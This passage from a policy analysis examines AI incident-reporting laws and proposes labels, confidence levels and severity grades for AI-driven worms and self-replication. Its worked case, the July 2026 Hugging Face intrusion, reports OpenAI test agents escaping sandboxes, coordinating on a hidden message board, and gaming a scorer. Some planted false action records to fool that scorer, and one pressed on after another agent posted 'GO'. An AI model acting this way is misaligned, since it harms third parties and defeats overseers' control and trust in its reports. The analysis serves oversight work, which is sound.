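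The requirement for actual harm was partly a political compromise. Legislators limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", among other changes to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The law's whistleblower chapter, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, keeps a wider definition. It covers stealing a model's weights even if the theft damages only property and even if the model is not a frontier model. But this definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, not what their employer must report.

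### Deadlines and exclusions in the state laws

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and for three of the four categories, harm must already have happened. Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to report that its agent was taking over a hospital's ventilators unless a patient had already been hurt or the deception clause applied. Legislators seem to have expected the rule to cover more, since the committee's analysis gives the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon.

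The ordinary deadlines also start at different times. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from either that point or a determination that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief on day 4 and confirms the incident on day 20. It must report to New York and Illinois by day 7, but it could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 20 and so has until day 35 to report to California.

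The reports are short. A California report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public can file through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state has to review only the developers' reports. All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws, so incident databases will get only anonymised annual summaries. California's summaries are due from January 2027.

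Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the fines for failing to report are small for the companies concerned. They are at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the first fine would be at most 0.01 percent of that. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

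The state duties also apply only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model that copied itself across Palisade's four machines almost certainly falls below that threshold. It has 27 billion parameters, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 600 trillion tokens, far more than is normal for a model of its size. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

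California's Department of Technology must review the law's scope every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the review covers definitions such as "frontier model" and "frontier developer", so the department can recommend extending the law to more developers. The review doesn't specifically cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

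### Three invented events

Suppose the following events happen in January 2027, when all three state laws apply, and that each involves a frontier model.

- **The copy.** An agent running a released model copies its weights to a rented server without permission and starts them there. The developer deletes the copy two days later. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.
- **The test.** During a hacking test, an agent running an unreleased model breaks into another company and reads its files. Cleaning up costs $2 million.
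- **The hospital.** A customer's agent, running a released model, spreads as a worm beyond the network it was working on and stops a hospital's systems for two days. Ambulances go elsewhere, and no patient is hurt.

The last row of the table shows the result under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Law | The copy | The test | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | No | No. After the delay, only if a high-risk system was involved and the harm was serious enough |
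| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, within 5 days | Probably not, because the model was never on the market | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, within 5 days |
| California | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies. If the loss of control injures a patient, yes, within 15 days |
| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California, but within 72 hours |
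| Illinois | As in California | As in California | As in California, but within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Probably, within 15 days | Probably not | Probably, within 15 days |

Under the state laws, whether the hospital worm must be reported can depend on luck. A single injury to a patient while an ambulance is diverted could turn an event that nobody has to report into a critical safety incident, even though the agent's behavior is the same. People could also dispute whether an illness that gets worse without treatment is a "bodily injury".

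A "no" in the table applies only to these AI laws. California separately requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes. A company hacked by an AI agent may therefore have to report an event that the agent's developer does not have to report.

### Whether the July intrusion was reportable

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged that the intrusion at Hugging Face probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three states. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, add that these laws require little more than a summary even when they apply. Only California's law was in force in July. The Governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, but it takes effect in 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier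 AI*.

The judgement is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, because nobody reported an injury and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

It is harder to decide whether the deception clause applies. SB 53 probably doesn't exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it "expressly excludes" it. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exclusion.

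They are less sure that the agents deceived anyone. An agent can break through a barrier without misleading the people who built it, and the public accounts available in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents' unapproved message board is relevant, but it would count as deception only if they used it to mislead OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and far from mass casualties. One could reasonably reply that the clause concerns what an event demonstrates rather than the harm it causes, and that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, both of which the July agents did. But somebody would still have to show that this made an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage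 materially more likely. The think tank's "likely" is therefore about right, and OpenAI could have filed a report without misreading the law. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the design of the clause, because the duty to report depends on whether an agent was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future risk. Developers often can't tell until somebody has investigated, and a report would help others to investigate.

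### Proposals to change the triggers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines four kinds:

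- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting at its own weights without authorisation.

Three of the four require no harm, so the bill would cover many events that the state laws miss. But it excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an intrusion identical to the one the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill therefore wouldn't appear to trigger its emergency powers.

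Arguably, the testing exclusion doesn't cover an agent that has reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could rely on that phrase instead. Legislators could fix this by applying the exclusion only while an event's effects stay inside the test.

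Another reason the bill may miss unreleased models is that it covers a company that offers "such technology" to third parties and earns at least $500 million from it. A model in internal testing may meet neither condition. The department could issue a rule changing which companies and technologies the bill covers, but only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

The exclusion matters because OpenAI's case is one of several. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and said that three Claude models had also escaped a testing environment.

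A Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "adverse AI incident" by risk as well as damage. The term covers loss-of-control scenarios and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Congress Docket's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also lists "scheming behavior". Including it would catch more precursors, but companies could disagree about what counts as scheming for the same reasons they could disagree about deception.

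Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They would reserve heavier duties for a narrow set of events and let regulators adjust the rules as they learn which events matter. Covino and colleagues want a standard procedure for reporting incidents involving internal models, specifying what to report, to whom and by when. OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for disclosing misalignment, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, but a company can change its own framework at any time.

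### Narrow triggers or near misses

Supporters of narrow triggers want companies to know exactly when they have to report. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Narrow triggers also spare regulators reports they have no time to read. If a law required developers to report every unexpected action, and 1 in 1,000 test runs produced such an action, Anthropic's review alone would have generated about 141 reports. A broad duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because they only have to report the ones they find.

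Concern about the volume of reports is a good reason not to require one for every odd result. The argument about clarity supports the current state laws less than it seems to, because a narrow trigger can still be vague. The "death or bodily injury" trigger is fairly clear but applies too late to give a warning, while the clause that can apply earlier depends on deception and catastrophic risk, which are both hard to judge.

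A reporting trigger can instead be broad and clear. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask AI companies how often an agent has acted outside its authorised boundary, for example by entering a system it had no permission to use, obtaining credentials nobody had issued to it or disabling monitoring. Companies can usually answer such questions from their logs. Limiting the duty to report to boundary crossings that reach a system outside the test would keep the number of reports manageable. An unnecessary report would also take little work, since the state reports are only a few lines long.

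Aviation provides the best-known evidence for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person files a report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

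This is good evidence that people will report near misses if it is safe to do so, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because cockpit warning systems, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't measure how often something happens, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

To keep reports confidential, an AI version would have to depend more on limiting who can read them. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report came from even without its name. The protection could still work much as it does for pilots. An engineer who had dismissed an alert that turned out to be real could report the mistake without risking punishment, and other developers could check their own systems for the same problem.

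## Combining the tests into a label, a confidence level and a severity grade

Readers of an AI incident report need to know what kind of event occurred, how good the evidence is and how much harm the event did. People classifying incidents can use the tests for replication and autonomy to determine the kind of event, but only if they agree on how to turn the answers into a label. The decision table below shows one way to do this. It is a new synthesis of those tests, so no database or standards body uses it, and nobody has tried it on a large set of incidents.

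### The decision table

| Label | Copied item | Does the copy work without the original? | Further copies? | Who chose how to get in? | Authorisation | Same label for a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional worm using AI tools | A program | Yes | Yes | Fixed code | Any | Yes |
| Prompt worm | An instruction text | Only when another agent reads it | Yes | The author of the text | Any | Yes |
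| AI-driven worm | Agent software, with or without a model | Yes, but it may borrow a model from another machine | Yes | A model | Any | Yes |
| Model self-replication | The agent's own weights and scaffold | Yes, and the original keeps running too | Not required | A model or a person | Any | Yes |
| Rogue replication | The agent's own weights and scaffold | Yes | Yes, enough to replace lost copies | A model | Outside human control | No |
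| Autonomous intrusion without replication | Nothing that keeps running alongside the original | Not applicable | No | A model | Any | Yes |

If an event matches two rows, the record should have both labels. Palisade's chain of four machines counts as model self-replication because each copy had its own weights and scaffold. It also counts as an AI-driven worm because the model worked out how to break into the next machine.

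Some events match no row, such as copying weights that nobody then runs or installing a different model. In these cases, a classifier should leave the label blank but keep the answers, which are still useful to anyone searching the records.

For five of the six labels, a demonstration gets the same label as a real attack, and a separate entry records the setting. The Toronto worm, for example, is an AI-driven worm with the setting "demonstration". Similarly, an intrusion that the owner agreed to keeps its label, and the authorisation entry records the agreement.

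Rogue replication is the exception because researchers who can end an experiment control it. If the copies escaped and nobody could stop them, the label would change to rogue replication and the setting to "in the wild".

### What a single score hides

If a classifier multiplies an event's severity by the probability that it happened and publishes only the product, very different events can get the same score. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reportedly copied itself to one spare server. The logs are nearly complete, so the probability is 90 percent. The severity is 5 out of 100, which gives a score of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Suppose also that an anonymous post describes thousands of copies spreading through hospital networks. The severity would be 90, but the probability is only 5 percent, so the score is again 0.05 × 90 = 4.5.

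These events need different responses. The server's owner should fix the security hole, and further investigation will hardly change the score. The hospital story needs investigation first, because its score will eventually move close to 0 or 90. The combined number might help an insurer set premiums across many events, but it is little help in deciding how to respond to one of them.

Uncertainty can also affect a severity score without being multiplied into it. The curl bug first scored 9.8 partly because analysts assumed the worst where they lacked information.

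### The 2009 pandemic phases

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a similar problem in 2009, when people read a label for spread as a measure of severity. On 11 June it declared phase 6, a pandemic, because a new H1N1 influenza virus was causing community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. The criterion did not depend on how ill people became. But for over six years WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed those words on 4 May, after a query from a CNN reporter. Most infections turned out to be mild, and the Council of Europe later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition to declare a pandemic.

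*The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (Doshi) argues that both sides were partly right. WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza, so it had no definition to change. It had defined only the phases, and the criteria for those had changed. Under the 2005 guidelines, the 2009 virus would not have qualified, because it was not a new subtype.

WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an independent committee's review of WHO's response, found no evidence of malfeasance but criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity and the failure to clear up the confusion. It recommended measuring severity separately from the definition and stating how uncertain each estimate was.

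Doshi disagrees about the definition, arguing that if "pandemic" implies nothing about severity, governments have no clear reason to keep pandemic plans separate from their ordinary influenza programmes. This is a good argument for making the plans depend on severity, but a government can do that without changing the label, by acting only when a pandemic reaches a certain level of severity.

Severity was also too uncertain in 2009 to be the basis for the label. In an early study of hospital patients in Mexico, 41 percent of those who became critically ill died. In August, American advisers published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 US deaths, about five times the later estimates. If the label had depended on severity, WHO might have had to keep changing it while the virus spread.

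WHO now has a separate method for grading severity, set out in *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)*. Countries use it every influenza season, so they will be practised in it before the next pandemic. WHO (2013) also takes severity into account in its revised phases, so the separation isn't complete.

### How sure the classifier is

Epidemiologists already have names for degrees of certainty. CDC's *Lesson 1*, from a course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the 1996 definitions for measles:

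- A suspected case is any illness with fever and a rash.
- A probable case has the full set of symptoms, such as a rash lasting at least three days, but no useful laboratory result and no link to a confirmed case.
- A confirmed case has a positive laboratory test, or has the full symptoms and a link to a confirmed case.

A suspected case can later become confirmed or "not a case". Some cases stay suspected or probable permanently, because officials may decide not to test everybody in a large outbreak. The appropriate confidence level depends on the purpose. Officials watching for plague want to hear about every possible case and accept false alarms, while someone studying the cause of an outbreak wants only patients who certainly had the disease. Similarly, a company's security team should act on suspected replication, but a researcher counting replications should use confirmed cases.

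The course also warns against relying on laboratory cultures alone, because an organism can be present without causing disease. Model weights can likewise be stored on a machine without anyone running them.

Measles is a known disease with a reliable test, whereas the first agent to replicate in the wild would be something nobody had confirmed before. Scientists looking for extraterrestrial life have the same difficulty. *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (Green, Hoehler and colleagues, 2021) proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. At Level 1, scientists have found a possible sign of life. By Level 2 they have ruled out contamination from Earth, by Level 3 they have shown that life fits the environment, and by Level 4 they have ruled out non-biological explanations. Level 5 adds independent evidence, and Level 6 deals with objections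 raised by other scientists after the announcement. Level 7 requires a follow-up investigation, perhaps with its own space mission.

Green and colleagues applied the scale to a Martian meteorite in which researchers reported signs of ancient life in 1996. Other scientists then found non-biological explanations for the same features, and most now think the signs are probably not from life. The public heard a claim and then a refutation, but on the scale the finding would have been Level 3, which is useful progress but well short of proof. NASA was more careful in September 2025, when it announced a "potential biosignature" in a Martian rock. NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) mentions the scale and quotes the project scientist as saying that non-biological explanations are less likely but "we cannot rule them out".

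Seven levels are probably too many for AI incidents. The WHO review criticised the pandemic scale for having more phases than there were different responses, and a seven-level AI scale could have the same problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also thought it would be hard to get everyone to adopt any one scale for signs of life. The levels below keep the names from epidemiology and, like the CoLD scale, require ruling out ordinary explanations and getting an independent check.

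| Confidence | Evidence that an agent replicated | Evidence that a model made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One sign that fits, such as an unexplained model process or the agent's own statement | The style of the code, or a report from the victim |
| Probable | Several signs fit and investigators have ruled out ordinary explanations, such as a download by the machine's owner | Actions too fast for a person to review, but no record of the instructions |
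| Confirmed | Logs of the original sending and starting the copy, and a test of the copy with the original disconnected | The operator's instructions and a complete log of the agent's actions |
| Independently confirmed | An outside party reaches the same result from the original data | The same |
| Not a case | Good evidence of another explanation | Good evidence that a person or fixed code made the decisions |

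As with measles, a link to a confirmed case can replace some of the direct evidence. If investigators have confirmed a worm on 20 machines and find the same agent software on a 21st, along with traffic to it from one of the 20, they can confirm the new infection without disconnecting anything.

The confidence level applies to one claim, not to the whole event. For JadePuffer, the timing makes it probable that nobody approved each step, but the claim that the agent chose its victim is rated "not a case".

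### Grading an event that did no damage

Since 1990, the nuclear industry has used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to grade events, including those that did no damage. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation Level 4.

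Raters consider three areas and use the highest result:

- **People and the environment.** For large accidents, raters use the amount of radioactive material that escaped. Doses would be misleading, because a good evacuation can keep them low even after a very serious accident.
- **Barriers inside the plant.** A reactor core that melts counts here even if the building contains all the radioactive material.
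- **Defence in depth.** Raters look at which safety measures failed and how many were left.

The last area covers events with no actual consequences, nearly all of which would otherwise be rated Level 0. Such an event can reach Level 3 at most, and only if a serious accident could have happened if every safety measure had failed.

The cap stops a near miss from outranking a fatal accident, but it also gives the same grade to a near miss that could have killed ten people and one that could have killed ten thousand. That is acceptable if the grade describes what happened and the record includes a separate description of what could have happened.

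INES can't be applied directly to AI incidents because it excludes malicious acts, and because AI harms have no common unit comparable to the amount of radiation released. The scale proposed here still follows INES in using the highest result as the severity grade and in capping the grade for near misses.

| Grade | Harm | Safeguards lost, if there was no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Minor, with repairs taking hours | One failed, but at least two others were left |
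| 2 | Serious harm to one organisation | Only one was left |
| 3 | Serious harm to several organisations | None was left, and only luck prevented harm |
| 4 | Deaths, disruption of essential services, or a growing number of copies that nobody can shut down | Not applicable |
| 5 | Mass casualties, or a national emergency that people cannot bring under control | Not applicable |

Copies that nobody can shut down reach grade 4 even before they do any damage, for the same reason that INES rates the amount of material released rather than the dose people receive. The Toronto worm gets grade 0 because it harmed nobody and stayed inside its sealed network.

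With all three fields, some of the earlier cases look like this:

| Event | Label | Setting | Confidence in the label | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm | AI-driven worm | Demonstration | Confirmed | 0 |
| Palisade's chain | Model self-replication and AI-driven worm | Demonstration | Confirmed | 0 |
| JadePuffer | Autonomous intrusion without replication | In the wild | Probable | 2 |
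| Invented hospital post | Rogue replication | In the wild | Suspected | 4 or 5, if true |

### How Fukushima went from Level 5 to Level 7

The first severity grade is often wrong. On 18 March 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant at Level 5. Units 1, 2 and 3 had separate ratings, according to UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011). On 12 April the regulator raised the accident's rating to Level 7 and treated the three units as a single event, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*.

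The new estimate of the release was enough to raise the rating, even without combining the units. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) put the release at the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and described Level 7 as more than several tens of thousands. If the material came from those three units, at least one of them must have released at least a third of it, or about 123,000 terabecquerels, which would have reached Level 7 by itself.

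The rule for counting events could change the grade of an AI incident. If an agent does serious harm to each of five companies, five records would each get grade 2 on the proposed scale, but one record for the whole campaign would get grade 3. Each record should therefore state what counts as one event.

Level 7 also covers a wide range. The regulator estimated that Fukushima released about 7 percent as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, and another Japanese agency's estimate implies 12 percent. The two accidents would be about one level apart on a scale where each level is ten times worse than the last, but INES has no Level 8. An AI incident record should give the underlying figures, such as the number of machines or people affected, next to the grade. It should also date early grades and mark them as provisional, so that raising a grade later doesn't look like an attempt to hide the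 earlier one.

### Scales for loss of control

Two proposed scales deal specifically with AI systems getting out of human control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written by three staff members of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. It draws on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels and uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

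| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or more frequent or sophisticated behaviour |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or active undermining of safety mechanisms |
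| 5, emergency | Failed controls and harm at scale, or an AI system pursuing misaligned aims with cascading effects |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That is a sensible line for a policymaker to draw, and the scale reasonably summarizes the overall state of the world. It works less well for grading one event, because it combines setting, frequency, number of indicators and harm. A model that copied itself across a sealed laboratory against instructions would be Level 1, but a single agent that misled a customer in real use would be Level 2.

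The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) has since applied the scale to particular incidents and put three at Level 2, including one that UK AISI reported on 4 August 2026. In that incident, an agent that was allowed internet access during a cyber test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

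The analysis found three indicators in that case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The criteria for Level 3 include two indicators occurring together, and those for Level 4 include three in a single case. The wording doesn't make clear whether an event must meet all of a level's criteria or only one. The think tank chose Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from testing into the real world and the three incidents had one indicator in common. The published text could support Level 2, 3 or 4.

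Recording the label, confidence level and severity grade separately leaves less to argue about. The UK AISI case was an attempted autonomous intrusion without replication, on a real project, during a test. UK AISI ran the test and had the records, so the attempt is confirmed. The severity is 2 if the maintainer's review was the only safeguard left. People may dispute whether it was, but they can settle this by finding out what other checks the project had.

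The other scale, from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), has three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It grades events only by severity and persistence, so the quality of the evidence does not affect the grade. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. The scale is useful for planning for a national emergency but too coarse for sorting everyday incidents, because the UK AISI case and far more harmful intrusions would all count as deviation or fall below it.

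### An agent that moves without leaving a copy

Suppose an agent on server A breaks into server B, copies its weights and scaffold there, starts the copy, and deletes itself from A after both have run for a few seconds. Somebody could argue that this is model self-replication, since the agent started a working copy of itself on another machine.

The table gives the label "autonomous intrusion without replication", because the agent migrated, as Creeper did, and left only one copy to stop. The record should still mention the migration. The agent completed every step that replication requires, so anyone assessing the model's capabilities should treat the move as evidence that the model can replicate.

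The label is hard to confirm because investigators have to show that no other copy of the agent exists. They can confirm from B's logs that the agent is running on B, but to rule out other copies they would have to check A and every other machine it could have reached. Until they have done so, "without replication" is only probable. If they find the original still running on A, the label changes to model self-replication.

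### A person who starts a worm that then needs nobody

Suppose a criminal gives an agent a single instruction to spread and has no further involvement. The agent breaks into machines with GPUs, installs its own weights and scaffold, and starts copies that do the same. The criminal chose the goal and perhaps the first victim, but the model chose how to enter every machine. The event is therefore both an AI-driven worm and model self-replication. A human launch doesn't rule out the worm label, since a person also launched the Morris worm.

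It is harder to decide whether this is rogue replication. If the criminal can still send a command that shuts down every copy, the worm is under human control. If no such command exists and the copies keep finding enough computing power to replace those that defenders remove, it is rogue replication. Victims would hardly notice the difference. The label could also change during an outbreak, for example if the criminal lost the password needed to send the command.

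Investigators may not learn whether the worm has a shutdown command until they have examined the code or caught the criminal. They can use the first two labels immediately and record rogue replication as suspected. The criminal's claim to have lost control is weak evidence, because it might reduce their blame. A record of a failed attempt to stop the worm would be much stronger evidence.

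## A worked classification of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The July intrusion is a good test of the decision table because people had to classify it twice, with very different evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done on its servers but not who or what the attacker was. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a technical report, and outside investigators had read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

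OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. Many tasks may have been impossible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw offers no way in for 30 to 40 percent of the target programs.

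From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate from one another. On 8 July, some agents that couldn't solve their tasks set up a message board inside the service that supplied their software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood researcher, reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents bypassed security controls at both companies.

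Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the software. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the agents had little to gain from the intrusion and could have submitted the flags they already had.

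They first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

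On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to a store of Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by trying to warn the victim. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July.

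### The classification on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had established that the attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that an autonomous agent system had run the attack. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards.

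That gap makes it hard to tell whether the agents replicated. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and "self-migrating command-and-control", meaning that the channel for directing the compromised machines moved from place to place by itself. Taken alone, this is migration, as with Creeper. But if the agents were using an open-weight model, they might have been installing it on captured machines and running from there, which would have made the swarm an AI-driven worm. Hugging Face did not report finding a model on its own servers, but it did not know who ran the machines the attack came from. The best label was "autonomous intrusion without replication", though the absence of replication was only suspected.

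The evidence that a model was making the decisions was stronger. The number and pace of the actions made it unlikely that a person had approved each one. Without the agents' instructions, though, it was probable but not confirmed that a model was deciding, as with JadePuffer.

The correct entry for who chose Hugging Face as a target was "unknown", because the company's account did not show this. Entering "a person" because people had picked the victims in nearly every earlier attack would have been wrong, and it would have sent investigators looking for a criminal who did not exist.

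The event warranted a provisional severity grade of 2, serious harm to one organisation. Hugging Face was still checking whether the attacker had reached data belonging to customers or partners.

### The classification at the end of August

| Field | 16 July | End of August |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Autonomous intrusion without replication | The same |
| Confidence that models made the decisions | Probable | Independently confirmed |
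| Confidence that nothing replicated | Suspected | Probable |
| Model | Unknown | An unreleased OpenAI model (about 95 percent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 percent) |
| Who set the goal | Unknown | OpenAI, which wanted the agents to pass a hacking test |
| Who chose Hugging Face | Unknown | The agents |
| Who approved the steps | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| Authorisation | Forbidden by Hugging Face; operator's position unknown | Forbidden by both companies |
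| Setting | In the wild | In the wild, after starting in a test |
| Attempts to hide actions | Unknown | Yes, mainly from the scoring software |
| Severity | 2, provisional | 2, or 3 if the record includes the damage to OpenAI |

The label stayed the same while most of the other entries changed. Anyone who checked only the label would have missed the most important discovery of those six weeks, that no person had decided to attack Hugging Face.

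The entry on approval should be "nobody", even though agents gave one another permission, because no agent had the authority to give it. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if somebody had authorised it. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

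OpenAI was clearer about what it authorised than operators often are. The task instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw, which ruled out every other route, including one through another company. The authorisation entry is therefore "forbidden" rather than "not addressed".

Investigators could also say more about intent than they usually can. Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained false records of an agent's actions, which agents planted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

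Whether the agents had a goal that nobody had given them is more debatable. The assigned goal explains much of what they did. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) is about 47. This suggests that most of the agents were looking for a way round a task they could not do. But some agents risked their own runs, and occasionally wrecked them, to gather information for others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to. It would be premature to record either answer as confirmed.

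OpenAI treats the agents' attacks on its own systems as separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored passwords and keys. A single record covering both companies would get grade 3, for serious harm to several organisations. Two linked records are better, because the victims and the test runs differ, and a different unreleased model caused part of the damage at OpenAI.

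### How far outsiders could check OpenAI's account

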